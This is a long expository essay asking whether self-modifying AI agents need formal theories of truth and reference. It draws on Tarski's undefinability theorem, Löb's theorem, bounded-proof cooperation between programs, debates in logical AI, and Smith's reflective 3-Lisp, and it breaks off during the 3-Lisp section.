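# Whether self-modifying agents need theories of truth and reference

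## What truth, reference and self-reference mean for an agent that rewrites itself

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own code or build the program that replaces it. The program that acts after the change is its successor. Before the change, the agent or its builder needs a way to tell a good successor from a bad one, and researchers disagree about what that requires. Some think the agent needs a formal account of truth, or of what its symbols refer to. Others think a theory of AI should mention only programs, inputs, outputs and resources. The disagreement depends on a few results from mathematical logic, mainly by Alfred Tarski, Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, about what a reasoner can establish about its own reasoning.

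Suppose a program runs the pumps of a small reservoir. It reads water levels, sends commands to valves, and uses a built-in prover to check each day's schedule against conditions such as "tank_3 never overflows". It has drafted a faster version of itself. A builder could ask whether the draft computes the right outputs, whether what it proves is true, and whether its symbols stand for the same things as they do in the current version.

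The answers can differ for the same successor. One that consists of a single enormous table of readings and commands might get every output right but prove nothing, while one with a faultless prover might spend so long on each schedule that the tank overflows. Or suppose the rewrite also changes the driver that connects names to valves, and the new driver counts tanks from zero instead of one. The successor can then produce exactly the same command strings as before, and its proofs can still be correct arithmetic, but the water goes into the wrong tank.

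### Languages, theories and models

A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings count as sentences. A theory adds axioms and rules of inference, and a proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a given sequence is a proof. The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Below, F is any consistent theory with at least that much arithmetic, and "F ⊢ A" means that F proves A.

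So far the symbols have no meaning. A model gives them meaning by specifying a collection of objects and an interpretation of the symbols over it. The standard model of arithmetic is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a true sentence of arithmetic is one that holds there. Gödel's first theorem implies that F also has non-standard models, which contain extra "infinite" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. These models explain a good deal about what F cannot prove.

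Gödel also assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. This kind of coding is familiar in software, where a program is already a string of bits. The coding yields a formula Prov(x) that holds of exactly the code numbers of sentences that F proves. "Prov(S)" is short for Prov applied to the code number of S.

*The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) distinguishes the object language, which is the language under discussion, from the metalanguage, which is the language used to discuss it. These terms are relative, because discussing the metalanguage requires a further metalanguage.

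### What a definition of truth has to deliver

Tarski wanted a definition of "true sentence" for a given language, and he began by fixing what would count as success. A good definition must imply, for every sentence of the language, an equivalence of this kind:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The T-schema is the pattern "X is true if and only if p", where X names the sentence p. Tarski used it as a test that a definition of truth has to pass, though people often quote it as his definition. He complained about a critic who had confused the two. Each instance of the schema is at most a partial definition, covering a single sentence.

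Tarski defines truth using satisfaction, a relation between objects and formulas that have gaps in them. For example, snow satisfies "x is white", where "x" marks the gap. He first specifies which objects satisfy the simplest formulas, then gives rules for compounds (objects satisfy "A or B" if they satisfy at least one of the two). A sentence has no gaps, so either all objects satisfy it or none do, and the true sentences are those that all objects satisfy.

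Truth is easy to define for a small enough language, and difficulties arise only with richer ones. *Truth and Proof* (Tarski 1969) considers a fragment of English with exactly 1,000 sentences and no word for "true". Truth can be defined for this fragment by writing out a thousand equivalences, one for each sentence, and joining them together. A pump controller with a fixed set of status messages could store such a definition as a table.

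In its general form, the T-schema also requires the right-hand side to translate the named sentence into the metalanguage. When the pump program applies the schema to its own sentences, translation is trivial, and it can safely accept "'tank_3 is full' is true if and only if tank_3 is full". When it applies the schema to its successor's sentences, the same line is correct only if the successor's "tank_3" refers to the same tank as its own. So nobody can determine whether a successor's theorems are true without first determining, or assuming, what its symbols refer to.

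### Why a language cannot define its own truth

By the T-schema, the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski traced this contradiction to two assumptions. The first is that the language contains names for its own sentences and a word "true" that obeys the schema. The second is that ordinary logic holds. He kept ordinary logic and rejected languages that satisfy the first assumption.

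The formal version uses the diagonal lemma to build such a sentence inside arithmetic, which has no word "this". For any formula A(x) with one gap, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that F ⊢ D ↔ A(D), where A(D) applies A to D's code number. Now suppose the language of F contained a truth predicate, a formula True(x) for which F proved every instance of the T-schema.

1. Apply the lemma to "not True(x)". This gives a sentence K with F ⊢ K ↔ not True(K).
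2. The T-schema for K gives F ⊢ True(K) ↔ K.
3. Together they give F ⊢ K ↔ not K, so F is inconsistent, contrary to assumption.

A consistent theory with enough arithmetic has no such formula in its own language, which is Tarski's undefinability theorem. A parallel argument shows that no formula of arithmetic holds, in the standard model, of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. The lemma gives only a provable equivalence between K and a statement about a certain number, which is not enough to show that K refers to itself. This kind of self-reference requires only coding and substitution.

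Tarski's theorem leaves the builder of a self-modifying agent several ways to handle truth. It rules out only defining, within a language, a single truth predicate for that whole language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* recounts, Azriel Levy showed that set theory can define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, and every sentence falls under some level. Truth for a whole language can also be defined in a metalanguage that Tarski called "essentially richer", which in the languages he treated meant having variables of a higher logical type. Where no richer language is available, he saw nothing essentially wrong with adding "true" as an undefined word and governing it by axioms.

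Tarski's theorem does not imply that each generation of a self-improving AI must have a richer language than the last, since a program can become faster or more accurate without defining truth for anything. The question is a natural one, and a writer who disclaimed any training in the subject asked roughly this in a forum post, *Tarski's truth sentences and MIRI's AI*, about the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies such agents. Tarski's construction is hard to apply to self-modification because it lets a richer language define truth for a poorer one, whereas the earlier program has to judge a later one whose language is usually just as rich or richer.

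### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

An agent that cannot define truth might instead check that its theory F never proves a contradiction. The sentence Cons(F), defined as "not Prov(0 = 1)", expresses this. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if F is consistent, F does not prove Cons(F). His first theorem supplies a sentence G that F cannot prove if F is consistent. The proof of that result can be formalized in F, so F ⊢ Cons(F) → G. If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent.

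The theorem depends on how one writes the formula for provability, which leaves a loophole, though not a useful one. J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant that counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, the variant picks out the same sentences as Prov, and F can prove "consistency" in Rosser's sense. But F can prove this because 0 = 1 has a short refutation, and Rosser's rule discards by definition any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number. An agent that proved it would learn nothing about whether its prover goes wrong.

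Consistency is a weak guarantee because a consistent theory can prove false things. A builder would like soundness, which means that everything F proves is true. F's language has no truth predicate, so it cannot express soundness this way in a single sentence. The standard substitute is the soundness schema, also called a reflection principle, which avoids the word "true". It is an infinite family of statements, one for each sentence S, of the form "if S is provable, then S", or Prov(S) → S.

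Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that F can prove only those instances for which it already proves S. His proof relies on three facts about Prov, now known as the derivability conditions.

- **Necessitation:** if F ⊢ A, then F ⊢ Prov(A).
- **Distribution:** F ⊢ Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
- **Internal necessitation:** F ⊢ Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

Suppose F ⊢ Prov(S) → S. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

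1. F ⊢ L ↔ (Prov(L) → S), by the choice of L.
2. F ⊢ Prov(L → (Prov(L) → S)), by necessitation applied to one half of line 1.
3. F ⊢ Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(S)), by distribution, used twice.
4. F ⊢ Prov(L) → Prov(S), because internal necessitation supplies Prov(Prov(L)).
5. F ⊢ Prov(L) → S, by the supposition that F ⊢ Prov(S) → S.
6. F ⊢ L, by lines 1 and 5.
7. F ⊢ Prov(L), by necessitation.
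8. F ⊢ S, by lines 5 and 7.

That is Löb's theorem. Gödel's second theorem follows by taking S to be 0 = 1. The soundness instance then amounts to Cons(F), so F can prove Cons(F) only if it proves 0 = 1. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, an informal walkthrough, uses "I am Santa Claus" for S, which shows how suspicious the argument looks. At the referee's suggestion, Löb added a version to his paper that replaces "provable" with "true". It considers the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", and the same steps then prove any A. The steps don't use negation, so removing negation from the logic doesn't block them.

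The result still seems odd, because Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so every instance of its soundness schema is true. But suppose a theory F does not prove a sentence S. Then F plus "not S" is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, which amounts to the claim that F does not prove S. So F plus "not S" has a model in which S is false but some "number" codes a proof of S. Since F does not actually prove S, that number must be one of the infinite, non-standard ones. The soundness instance for S fails in this model, and because it is also a model of F, F cannot prove the instance.

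The schema would be useful to the pump program because its successor will prove sentences about schedules that nobody has drawn up yet. If both programs reason in F, the schema would let the old one establish in advance that whatever the new one proves will hold. But by Löb's theorem, the old program can establish this for a given sentence only if F already proves that sentence. This is known as the Löbian obstacle in the literature on self-modifying agents.

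### Definable, provable, decidable

Discussions of AI often confuse definability, provability and decidability. A set is definable in a language if some formula of that language is true, in the standard model, of exactly the set's members. A sentence is provable relative to a particular theory, and a sentence that one theory cannot prove may be an axiom of another. A set is decidable if some program always halts and correctly determines whether a given candidate is a member. A weaker property is that a program can list the members one by one, even if it can never confirm that a candidate not yet listed won't appear later.

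| Set of sentences | Definable in arithmetic? | Can a program list it? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms of Peano arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theorems of Peano arithmetic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sentences Peano arithmetic does not prove | Yes | No | No |
| True sentences of arithmetic | No | No | No |

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, which adds to the confusion. Gödel's sentence G is undecidable in F because F neither proves nor refutes it, while the set of F's theorems is undecidable because no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether F proves it.

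No general method can always answer the first question about a successor, whether it computes the right outputs, and this limit involves no notion of truth inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel describes work, which Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, showing that no general method decides whether an equation in whole numbers has a solution. Suppose one program searches for a solution to such an equation and prints "found" if it finds one, while another runs forever and prints nothing. The two behave alike if and only if the equation has no solution. So no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether their outputs agree. And if F proves no false statement of the form "this equation has a solution", then some such pair behaves alike but F cannot prove that it does. Because the limit is on general methods, a builder comparing two particular pump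 schedulers may still find a proof quickly.

Some useful theories don't have these limits. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations.

### What fixes the reference of a symbol

Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for. *Tarski's theory of truth*, a set of lecture notes (Speaks, 2005), defines it in Tarski's manner for a toy language by listing cases: a name designates an object if the name is "Bob" and the object is Bob, or the name is "Jane" and the object is Jane, and so on. A program's table of names and hardware addresses is a similar list. Such a list pairs each name with an object but leaves open what makes the name refer to that object, which is what philosophers want a theory of reference to explain.

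The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets out two main accounts of proper names. On the descriptive account, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description that the speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke objected that people can refer without any such description. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still ask who Feynman is, and the question is about Feynman. On the causal account, which Kripke helped to develop, someone names the object, and later speakers borrow the reference through a chain of communication that goes back to that naming. Another approach makes reference depend on how speakers use the word now.

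Suppose workers demolish the reservoir's third tank, build a smaller one in its place and connect it to the old wires. If the program's records describe tank_3 by its former capacity, then on the descriptive account "tank_3" refers to nothing. On a strict causal account, it still refers to the demolished tank. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, notes that such an account must explain how a name's reference can change when its original naming cannot. He adds that a name is typically attached to its bearer many times, through repeated perceptual encounters. On that version of the causal account, each new sensor reading would tie "tank_3" a little more firmly to the new tank. If present use determines reference, "tank_3" refers to the new tank as soon as the program starts filling it.

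According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson argued that theories of reference are neither necessary nor possible.

### A test of relevance, and two positions

From here on, **a result counts as relevant to design if a builder who knew it would choose differently among named options.** A theorem can be true, deep and about self-reference without meeting this test. The options must be named because almost anything can seem relevant to "building AI" in general.

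Suppose the builder of the pump program is choosing a language for its safety conditions, and the conditions need only addition. Arithmetic without multiplication is decidable, while arithmetic with it is not. That result passes because it gives the builder a reason to pick the smaller language. Now suppose the builder is choosing between two drafts by taking whichever handles more of a thousand recorded days correctly. Gödel's second theorem doesn't affect that choice, so it doesn't pass. A result can also pass by removing an option. For example, a builder might plan to have the agent prove the soundness schema for its own theory, and then approve any successor that reasons in that theory. The builder will drop this plan on learning Löb's theorem.

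Passing the test does not show that the agent itself needs a concept of truth. Löb's theorem and its proof involve only provability, meaning what a proof search would eventually find. A designer could base every decision on the theorem without ever writing a truth predicate.

Those who think agents do need an account of truth or reference start from the reason for trusting proofs. A proof is a string that passes a check, and it is worth acting on because what it establishes is true of the tanks, which is a claim about truth under an interpretation. An agent that approves successors on the strength of their proofs relies on some such claim, whether or not its designers wrote it down, and the theorems of Tarski and Löb limit how they can write it. Goals also depend on reference, since "keep tank_3 from overflowing" does not protect the tank if the successor's symbol no longer refers to it.

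On the computational view, a theory of AI should be stated only in terms of programs, inputs, outputs and resources. A proof checker and a successor are both programs, and the builder wants to know what they will do and what resources they will use. Tarski gives this view some support, since he remarked that a science needs no semantic terms if its subject matter does not include language. It is less clear that his remark applies to a program that reasons about its own sentences. On the computational view, the builder's mistake with the driver that counts tanks from zero was treating the command string, rather than what happens at the valve, as the output.

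## The view that AI theory needs only computational terms

The dispute over computational terms began as an argument about what the symbols in an AI program mean. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, favored logical AI, in which a program stores what it knows as sentences in a formal language and reasons mainly by logical inference. He thought that anyone who builds such a program has to assume correspondence theories of truth and reference. According to these theories, a belief is true if it agrees with the facts, and an internal term can stand for an external object, with an accuracy that people can judge.

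McCarthy (2006) bases his argument in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* on debugging. He points out that improving a robot includes finding its false beliefs and changing how it gathers information, so that its beliefs fit the facts better. A robot policeman needs debugging if it believes a car is going 20 mph when the car is going 75, or if its visual memory highlights a cow when it should have highlighted a car. The simplest test of reference is to ask a robot to pick up block B3 and see whether it picks up that block or another.

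The robot policeman's two faults need different repairs. Fixing the wrong speed may require a new radar, while fixing the cow error requires changing the link between the robot's internal symbol and the thing it is tracking. The pump driver that counts tanks from zero has the second kind of fault. McCarthy's distinction helps an engineer who knows only that the behavior is wrong find out which repair to make.

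In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), McCarthy grants that most AI programs, such as a chess program, need no philosophy, because the designer does it in advance and builds a restricted picture of the world into the program. But he adds that a program that reasons about what it can and cannot do needs some philosophical attitudes of its own. In an unfinished draft, *The correspondence theory is right for robots* (1983), he complains that critics of his view never offer an alternative account of what to put in a robot's database or what the entries mean.

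### Semantics as the designer's tool

In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, McDermott (1978) urged builders to define truth for their programs' internal notations as Tarski did, starting by assigning each basic symbol a denotation, such as an object or a predicate. The builder can then ask whether any given inference rule ever leads from truths to a falsehood.

McDermott's best example involves AMORD, a reasoning program from the 1970s whose users could define a symbol SHOW to mark goals. "(SHOW p)" appeared to mean that the system was currently interested in whether p was true. He imagined an insurance company that uses AMORD with a perverse rule that cancels John Doe's policy if anyone is interested in his health. Someone then asks whose health is bad. The program records the question as SHOW followed by a statement with a variable in place of a name. The variable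 matches "John Doe", and he loses his policy. The program matched its patterns correctly at every step, but nobody had settled what SHOW means when the statement contains a variable, so nobody could judge whether the rule was sound.

McDermott expected colleagues to reply that a program only has to work. He answered that its builders also have to understand it, because they never finish a practical program. They keep adding rules, and they would like new correct rules to leave the old ones correct. If a symbol has no settled meaning, they can't foresee how a new rule using it will interact with the rest.

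This argument is stronger for an agent that writes its own rules, but it also faces a difficulty. McDermott insisted that semantics is a tool for the designer and does not belong in the robot. An agent that rewrites itself takes over part of the designer's job, so either the designer must find a check in advance that covers every rule the agent might write, or the agent needs some version of semantics.

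McDermott later turned against part of this program. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) looks back at Patrick Hayes's proposal to write down commonsense knowledge in first-order logic and use Tarskian semantics to study the results without writing programs. Reichgelt (1987) lists McDermott among those who had held the position that the paper attacks. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agrees with the attack and identifies its targets as the claims that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the right theory of thinking.

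In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy also concedes that working out what caused an empty soda cup takes more than deduction. He says that a planner does something very like proving that its plan will work within a model of a situation, but that deciding whether the model fits the world well enough also takes other kinds of reasoning. So on McCarthy's account, a successor's proofs cannot by themselves show that "tank_3" is attached to the right tank.

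McDermott's doubts don't affect the insurance example, because the users of that rule needed to know what it meant. But they do limit where his earlier test is useful. Asking whether a rule preserves truth works well for deductive rules but poorly for rules of thumb, which everyone expects to fail now and then. An agent's code may contain far more rules of thumb than deductions.

### Meaning as a procedure

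William Woods's work in the early 1970s shows why many programmers felt no need for denotations. His LUNAR system answered geologists' questions about Moon rocks by translating each English question into a procedure that searched a database. A question about every sample became a loop that tested each one. Procedural semantics generalizes from systems like this and holds that a symbol's meaning is the procedure attached to it. In the pump program, the meaning of "tank_3 is full" would be a routine that reads a particular sensor and compares the reading with a limit.

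A defender of this view can reasonably reply to McCarthy that nobody compares a robot's beliefs directly with the facts. An engineer who says that the car was really going 75 has read a second, more reliable instrument, so debugging compares the result of one procedure with the result of another. If the two radars disagree, the engineer can say which one to replace without a theory of correspondence. A programmer can also build and run the procedural account, but can't work out what code to write from the phrase "corresponds to the facts".

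The view has more trouble when the agent improves its instruments. Suppose the successor replaces a float gauge with an ultrasonic one. The routine attached to "tank_3 is full" has changed, so under the simple version of procedural semantics the sentence has a new meaning. But the successor changed gauges because the new one is better at detecting the same condition. A defender can reply that the meaning is a more abstract procedure, which both gauges approximate. It is then hard to explain why that procedure is the right one without mentioning the water. McCarthy avoids the problem by denying that experiments define a robot's concepts. On his account, axioms describe some of the concepts' properties, and some of these axioms connect the concepts to objects through observations.

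Jerry Fodor raised a more general objection, which Winograd reports with some sympathy in *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*. Fodor argued that explaining how to organize a system of symbols so that it can hold a conversation or answer questions does not explain how the symbols relate to the world they are about. A question-answering program is one more thing whose symbols need a theory of meaning. Translating "tank_3 is full" into machine code leaves open how the machine code relates to the world. David Lewis had similarly said that a linguistic theory that translated English into a special vocabulary of "markers" explained meaning no better than translating English into French.

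Winograd accepted the objection but set it aside because technical progress did not seem to depend on answering it. That seems about right for a fixed program with people around it, since they know which tank the sensor is in and connect its readings to that tank without thinking about it. A program that rewrites its own drivers may change that connection, and then it matters who checks whether the readings still correspond to the right tank.

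Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, defends a related theory, "syntactic semantics", on which a symbol gets its meaning from its role among the other symbols in the system. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people could then understand each other, since no two people have the same system of symbols. Rapaport answers that speakers can negotiate meanings. The objection also applies to self-modification, because on a strict version of the theory any rewrite changes the meaning of every symbol. An agent that required its successor to keep exactly the same meanings would have to reject every change, so it would need some standard for which meanings are close enough to its own.

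### Whether computation needs representation

So far both sides have taken for granted what a computation is. Some philosophers, including Fodor, have held that computation requires representation. If they are right, a theory stated only in terms of programs, inputs and outputs already presupposes reference.

A single logic gate illustrates their argument. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high if both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes "and". If low stands for 1 and high for 0, it computes "or", since its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is. Nothing inside the gate makes either reading the right one. Brian Cantwell Smith, who later built a theory of reference into a programming language, thought that the ordinary vocabulary of computing depends on such readings, as when someone says that one part of a calculator represents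 the sum.

Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, define computation without representation. Roughly, a computing mechanism is one whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule that is sensitive only to differences between the states. The gate's rule can be described completely in terms of voltages, and "and" and "or" are two labels for it. The voltage description seems to be enough for a builder who wants to know whether two gates are interchangeable, but a builder asked for an "and" gate also needs to know what the customer's other circuits treat as 1.

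McCarthy thought that such ambiguities mostly disappear in practice. His 1999 paper *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* compares a robot's interaction with the world to a coded message. If an English text is encoded by replacing each letter with another, it usually has several possible readings when it is shorter than 21 letters and only one when it is longer. He expected a long history of interaction to leave a robot's symbols with essentially one interpretation, and he called this an empirical claim. If he was right, a builder might recover what a program's symbols refer to from a long enough record of its inputs and outputs, which would support the computational view more than his own.

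Elsewhere he was less favorable to that view. In 1996 he warned against systems that describe the world only as relations between the program's movements and its later observations, and wrote that such a system could not match a two-week-old baby. This now looks wrong as a forecast about what training on raw data can produce, since neural networks that learned by prediction can answer questions about physical objects. Checking those answers still requires someone to compare them with the objects.

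Mitchell Porter's 2012 criticism of "computational epistemology", made in an online discussion of how to build safe AI, was mostly about subjective experience. He argued that a computational theory of knowledge can model a thing as a state machine, meaning a set of states with rules for moving between them, but won't reveal what, if anything, the states are like from the inside. When one respondent suggested that a theory so incomplete must be invalid, Porter replied that it was a valid way to arrive at a state-machine model.

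Even with that concession, the pump builder still has everything needed to compare two drafts. Porter's claim about inner experience would affect a design only if the agent's goals mentioned experience, for instance if someone told it to prevent suffering. In a part of the exchange that did concern design, a respondent tied intelligence to an agent's morals. Porter answered, using only computational terms, that an algorithm's efficiency is at least partly independent of its goals, since otherwise all chess programs would be equally good.

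### Self-reference without semantics

Much of the logic relevant to self-modification can be stated in computational terms. Kleene's recursion theorem, for example, shows how programs can use their own source code. For any program g that takes source code and an input, there is a program e that does with each input y whatever g does with e's source code and y.

1. For any program p, let s(p) be the program that, on input y, runs p on the pair (p, y). Producing s(p) from p is a matter of text substitution.
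2. Let q be the program that, on the pair (x, y), runs g on (s(x), y).
3. Let e be s(q). On input y, e runs q on (q, y), so it runs g on (s(q), y), which is (e, y).

This is the diagonal lemma with programs in place of formulas. It contains no notion of truth or reference. A pump program can search for faster versions of itself without any theory of what "itself" denotes.

Rice's theorem follows from the recursion theorem. Let P be a property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. Then no checker correctly decides, for every program, whether it has P. Suppose a checker R did, and let A be a program that has P and B a program that lacks it. By the recursion theorem, some program runs R on its own source, then behaves like B if R outputs "yes" and like A if R outputs "no". R is wrong about that program in both cases.

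So a builder can't give the agent a perfect checker for "never opens a valve into a full tank." Instead, the agent could reject some good successors along with the bad ones, write successors only in a restricted language, or require a proof with each candidate. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the source text, such as its length, or to whether a program finishes a given schedule within a million steps, which the agent can check by running it.

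Soundness is harder to translate into computational terms. Suppose F proves that a program, which always halts, outputs "open". If the program actually outputs "closed", F can prove that too, by writing out the run step by step, so F is inconsistent. A builder who wants F's theorems about single halting runs to be true therefore needs only consistency, which means that a proof search will never find a contradiction. The same reasoning covers "the simulated tank never overflows", because if the tank overflows at step 900, F can prove that it does.

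Even a consistent theory can falsely prove that something will eventually happen. If F is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom that F is inconsistent. The extended theory proves that a search for a contradiction in F will eventually succeed, even though no contradiction exists. To rely on such proofs in F, the builder has to assume that whenever F proves that a program halts, the program does halt. This is still an assumption about programs. Tarski's theorem is an obstacle only to stating, in F's own language, a single assumption that covers sentences of every logical complexity.

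### Finite machines and bounded proofs

Whether a real machine halts when run without new input is decidable in principle, because its memory is finite, so one might conclude that none of these theorems applies to real machines. But nobody could ever carry out the method that decides it. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, and it either halts within that many steps or repeats a state and loops forever.

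Limiting the length of proofs appears to be a better way around the problem. Provₖ(S) means "S has a proof of at most k characters". For any particular S and k, F can prove "if Provₖ(S), then S". Either S has such a proof, in which case F proves S, or F can check every string of at most k characters and confirm that none proves S. So Löb's theorem doesn't rule out trusting bounded proofs case by case. But checking every string takes far more than k characters, and an agent would much prefer one short argument that works for every limit.

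Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extends Löb's theorem to agents with limited memory and time. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k. In the theorem's simplest form, suppose a theory F proves, for all k at once, that P(k) holds if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then F also proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. So if P(k) is false for large k, a sound F cannot prove that general statement about short proofs.

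Critch's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by defecting. In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

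When FairBot meets a copy of itself, the two cooperate if k is large enough. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which would make both searches run out and both programs defect. Critch reports that he got the question wrong at first, as did every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try it without hints.

1. Let P(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Since the players are identical, this is also the sentence that each of them tries to prove.
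2. If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and FairBot cooperates, so P(k) holds.
3. F can establish step 2 from the source code, for all k at once.
4. By the bounded theorem, F proves P(k) for every k above some threshold.
5. One general proof covers all those values. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, so for large k the result fits within k characters. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

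This gives a designer a reason to choose one program over another. An older design cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects if the opponent's code contains a single added comment, and it would defect against its own successor after almost any rewrite. FairBot can cooperate with a program written in another language if both act on proofs in the way the theorem requires. Löb's theorem lets the two agents rely on each other here, although it also keeps an agent from certifying its own proof system.

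Critch's argument assumed, among other things about how efficiently F can reason about its own proofs, that if a proof has n characters, F can prove that it exists in a number of characters proportional to n. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, drop this assumption for a specific system, Peano arithmetic with symbols for the two moves, and prove instead that the number of characters grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to very short proofs, whose length grows like a power of the logarithm of k. Language models wrote most of the formal development, about 159,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean, and Lean's small core program checked every theorem.

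Nobody has computed how large k has to be. As a rough estimate that ignores all constants, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k once k passes about 3.5 × 10^32 characters. Cooperation may well begin at a much smaller k, but someone building agents on a real computer can't infer that from the theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues also show that proving a bounded search will fail can take a longer proof than the search allows. Their argument concerns a program that searches, within k characters, for a proof that it will defect against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate, making the proved statement false, so in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. A proof that the search fails would also prove that the program defects, so it can't fit within k characters. This is the argument behind Rice's theorem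 with a limit on proof length. It matters for an agent that wants to prove that its prover will produce no contradiction in the next n characters. Such a proof exists for each n. Its length is known to be at least some fixed positive power of n, and Duclaux and colleagues consider it open whether about n characters are enough.

They assume that their proof system is sound, and use this to show that no opponent can exploit FairBot, which they call DupocBot. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, and whatever the system proves is true. FairBot's own code has no truth predicate, so the semantics is used by the people analyzing the program, as McDermott recommended. Each match is also a single halting run, so it would have been enough to assume that the system is consistent.

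One of their results is directly relevant to the logic gate. Their axioms establish that the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" stand for 0 and 1, but don't specify which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. So a program and its mirror image, with the two moves exchanged everywhere in its code, always make opposite moves against each other. FairBot's mirror image cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Since FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, FairBot defects when the two meet and its mirror image cooperates. This settled a problem that Critch and two co-authors had left open.

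McCarthy's comparison with coded messages fails here because the two readings are exactly symmetric, so a longer proof would not rule out either one. Only the payoff table distinguishes cooperating from defecting, and neither program uses it.

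## Two self-altering programming languages, with and without a theory of reference

In the early 1980s, two research projects explored how to design a language whose programs can inspect and change the interpreter that runs them. Brian Cantwell Smith started from a theory of what a program's symbols refer to, while Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand tried to do without one.

An interpreter is a program that carries out other programs, one expression at a time. Suppose the pump program contains (* 2 (+ level 1)). In Lisp, the language both efforts started from, the operation comes first, so this means twice the sum of level and 1. While the interpreter is working on "level", it relies on two other pieces of information. The environment is a table that gives each name's value, such as 4 for "level". The continuation is the rest of the computation, which here means adding 1, doubling the result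 and passing it on. Programs normally can't read either one. A program that could read them could determine what it was doing when a schedule ran late. If it could also change them, it could abandon the schedule and carry on elsewhere.

Lisp programs are lists, so a Lisp program can easily build and take apart other programs. Programmers had also written Lisp interpreters in Lisp, but such an interpreter is just another program, and editing it doesn't affect the interpreter that is actually running.

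Smith introduced his language, 3-Lisp, in his 1982 doctoral thesis. His 1984 paper *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* compares what the language does to a canoeist capsizing in rapids and swimming ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what they were doing when they capsized, and their conclusions have to change how they paddle. Similarly, a system that reasons about itself needs a causal connection in both directions between what it does and its description of itself. It also needs somewhere to reason, like the canoeist's riverbank, without disturbing the activity it is examining.

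### Designation and behavior

Smith thought that ordinary Lisp was a poor base for such a system because its central operation, evaluation, mixed up two relations. An expression designates whatever it stands for, and its behavior is what happens when the interpreter processes it. Procedural semantics cannot express this distinction. For example, the expression (+ 1 2) designates the number three, but the interpreter returns the numeral 3, which is a structure in the machine's memory. No interpreter can return the number itself, because it is not such a structure.

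A quote mark lets a Lisp program mention an expression instead of using it, so '2 designates the numeral 2. Yet every Lisp of the time evaluated (+ 1 '2) to 3, as if one could add a number to a numeral. Smith worked out the rule behind this, which relates what a structure s designates, Φ(s), to what the interpreter returns for it, Ψ(s).

- If Φ(s) is itself a structure inside the machine, then Ψ(s) = Φ(s).
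- Otherwise, Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s).

Evaluating '2 therefore returns what '2 designates, while evaluating (+ 1 1) returns another expression for the number that (+ 1 1) designates. Someone who knows only that an expression evaluates to 2 can't tell whether it designates a number or a numeral.

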